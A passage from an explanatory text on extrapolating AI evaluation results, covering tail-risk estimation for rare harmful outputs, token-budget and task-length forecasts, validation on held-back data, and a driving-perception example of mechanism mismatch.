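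The extreme-value method is imprecise, but better than the simpler method of fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. The bell curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled many answers to each query and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

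When harmful answers are rare, measuring how often they occur requires a very large number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number by steering the model toward harmful answers and correcting for the steering afterwards. If steering makes a behaviour 10,000 times more likely, one that normally appears once in 100,000 answers would appear about once in ten, and each occurrence would count as one ten-thousandth.

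Jones and colleagues assume that people will send the same kinds of queries in use as in the test. That assumption fails when an attacker rewords a request after each refusal or a user gives the model a new tool. Their forecast is therefore most useful for large numbers of ordinary users, and it doesn't replace a red team.

### Untested budgets and task lengths

Extending a measured curve is also the simplest way to forecast how a model would perform with more computing power. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests on a simulated company network, increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million could raise a model's average from 10 to about 16 of 32 steps. If each further tenfold increase also added six steps, the model would average 22 steps with a billion tokens and 28 with ten billion. The first forecast is plausible, since gains had not slowed at 100 million tokens. The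 second is much weaker, because a single step that needs a skill the model lacks could stop further progress.

Forecasts for longer tasks are just as uncertain. With a slope β of 0.6, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon implies a 17% success rate on a 160-hour task. The wide interval around the 12-hour estimate stretches that rate to a range of 11% to 37%. Even this range assumes that the slope and the shape of the curve hold for tasks far longer than any METR tested.

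### Testing an extrapolation on held-back data

Analysts can test an extrapolation method on existing data before using it to predict results beyond the tested range. They set aside the observations nearest the boundary, fit the curve to the rest, and report how well it predicts the ones they set aside. The gap between the fitted data and the predicted observations should be about as large as the planned extrapolation. For example, before forecasting results at a billion tokens from data up to 100 million, they should predict the results at 100 million from data up to 10 million. Lind's flutter comparison was a test of this kind, because he knew the speed at which the wing had broken.

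Repeating the test with different cut-offs shows whether the error is stable. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the four highest levels of reasoning effort. A straight line through the first two scores predicts 71.0% for the third, 11.7 points too high. A line through the second and third predicts 63.8% for the fourth, only 1.1 points too high. Reporting only the second error would make the method look far more reliable than it is.

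The mechanism may also change beyond the last observation, even if the error is small. No curve fitted to the standard scores could have predicted the 98.6% that GPT-6 Astra reached at maximum effort once the software preserved its reasoning.

Agreement between outputs also does not guarantee that the mechanism is the same within the tested range. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real road images with synthetic copies. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift a vision system's output by a set amount, and mapped the pixels that changed. Across three vision systems and ten image generators, similar outputs were at best a weak sign of similar maps. A steering system might choose the same angle for both images but rely on lane markings in one and something in the sky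 in the other. If so, a successful simulation would be poor evidence of how the system would steer on a new road.

Comparing mechanisms in this way can expose a bad simulator, but it requires examples from both sides of a limit. If nobody has yet crossed the limit, engineers need to know how the system works. The car described earlier detects obstacles only within 40 m. It stops in about 10 m from 20 mph and 20 m from 30 mph, and the formula for reaction and braking distance, fitted to those figures, correctly predicts 32 m from 40 mph. The formula is also right about the stopping distance from 65 mph, but at that speed the car will detect a stopped lorry too late to avoid it. An engineer could foresee this from the sensor's specification, but not from the stopping distances.
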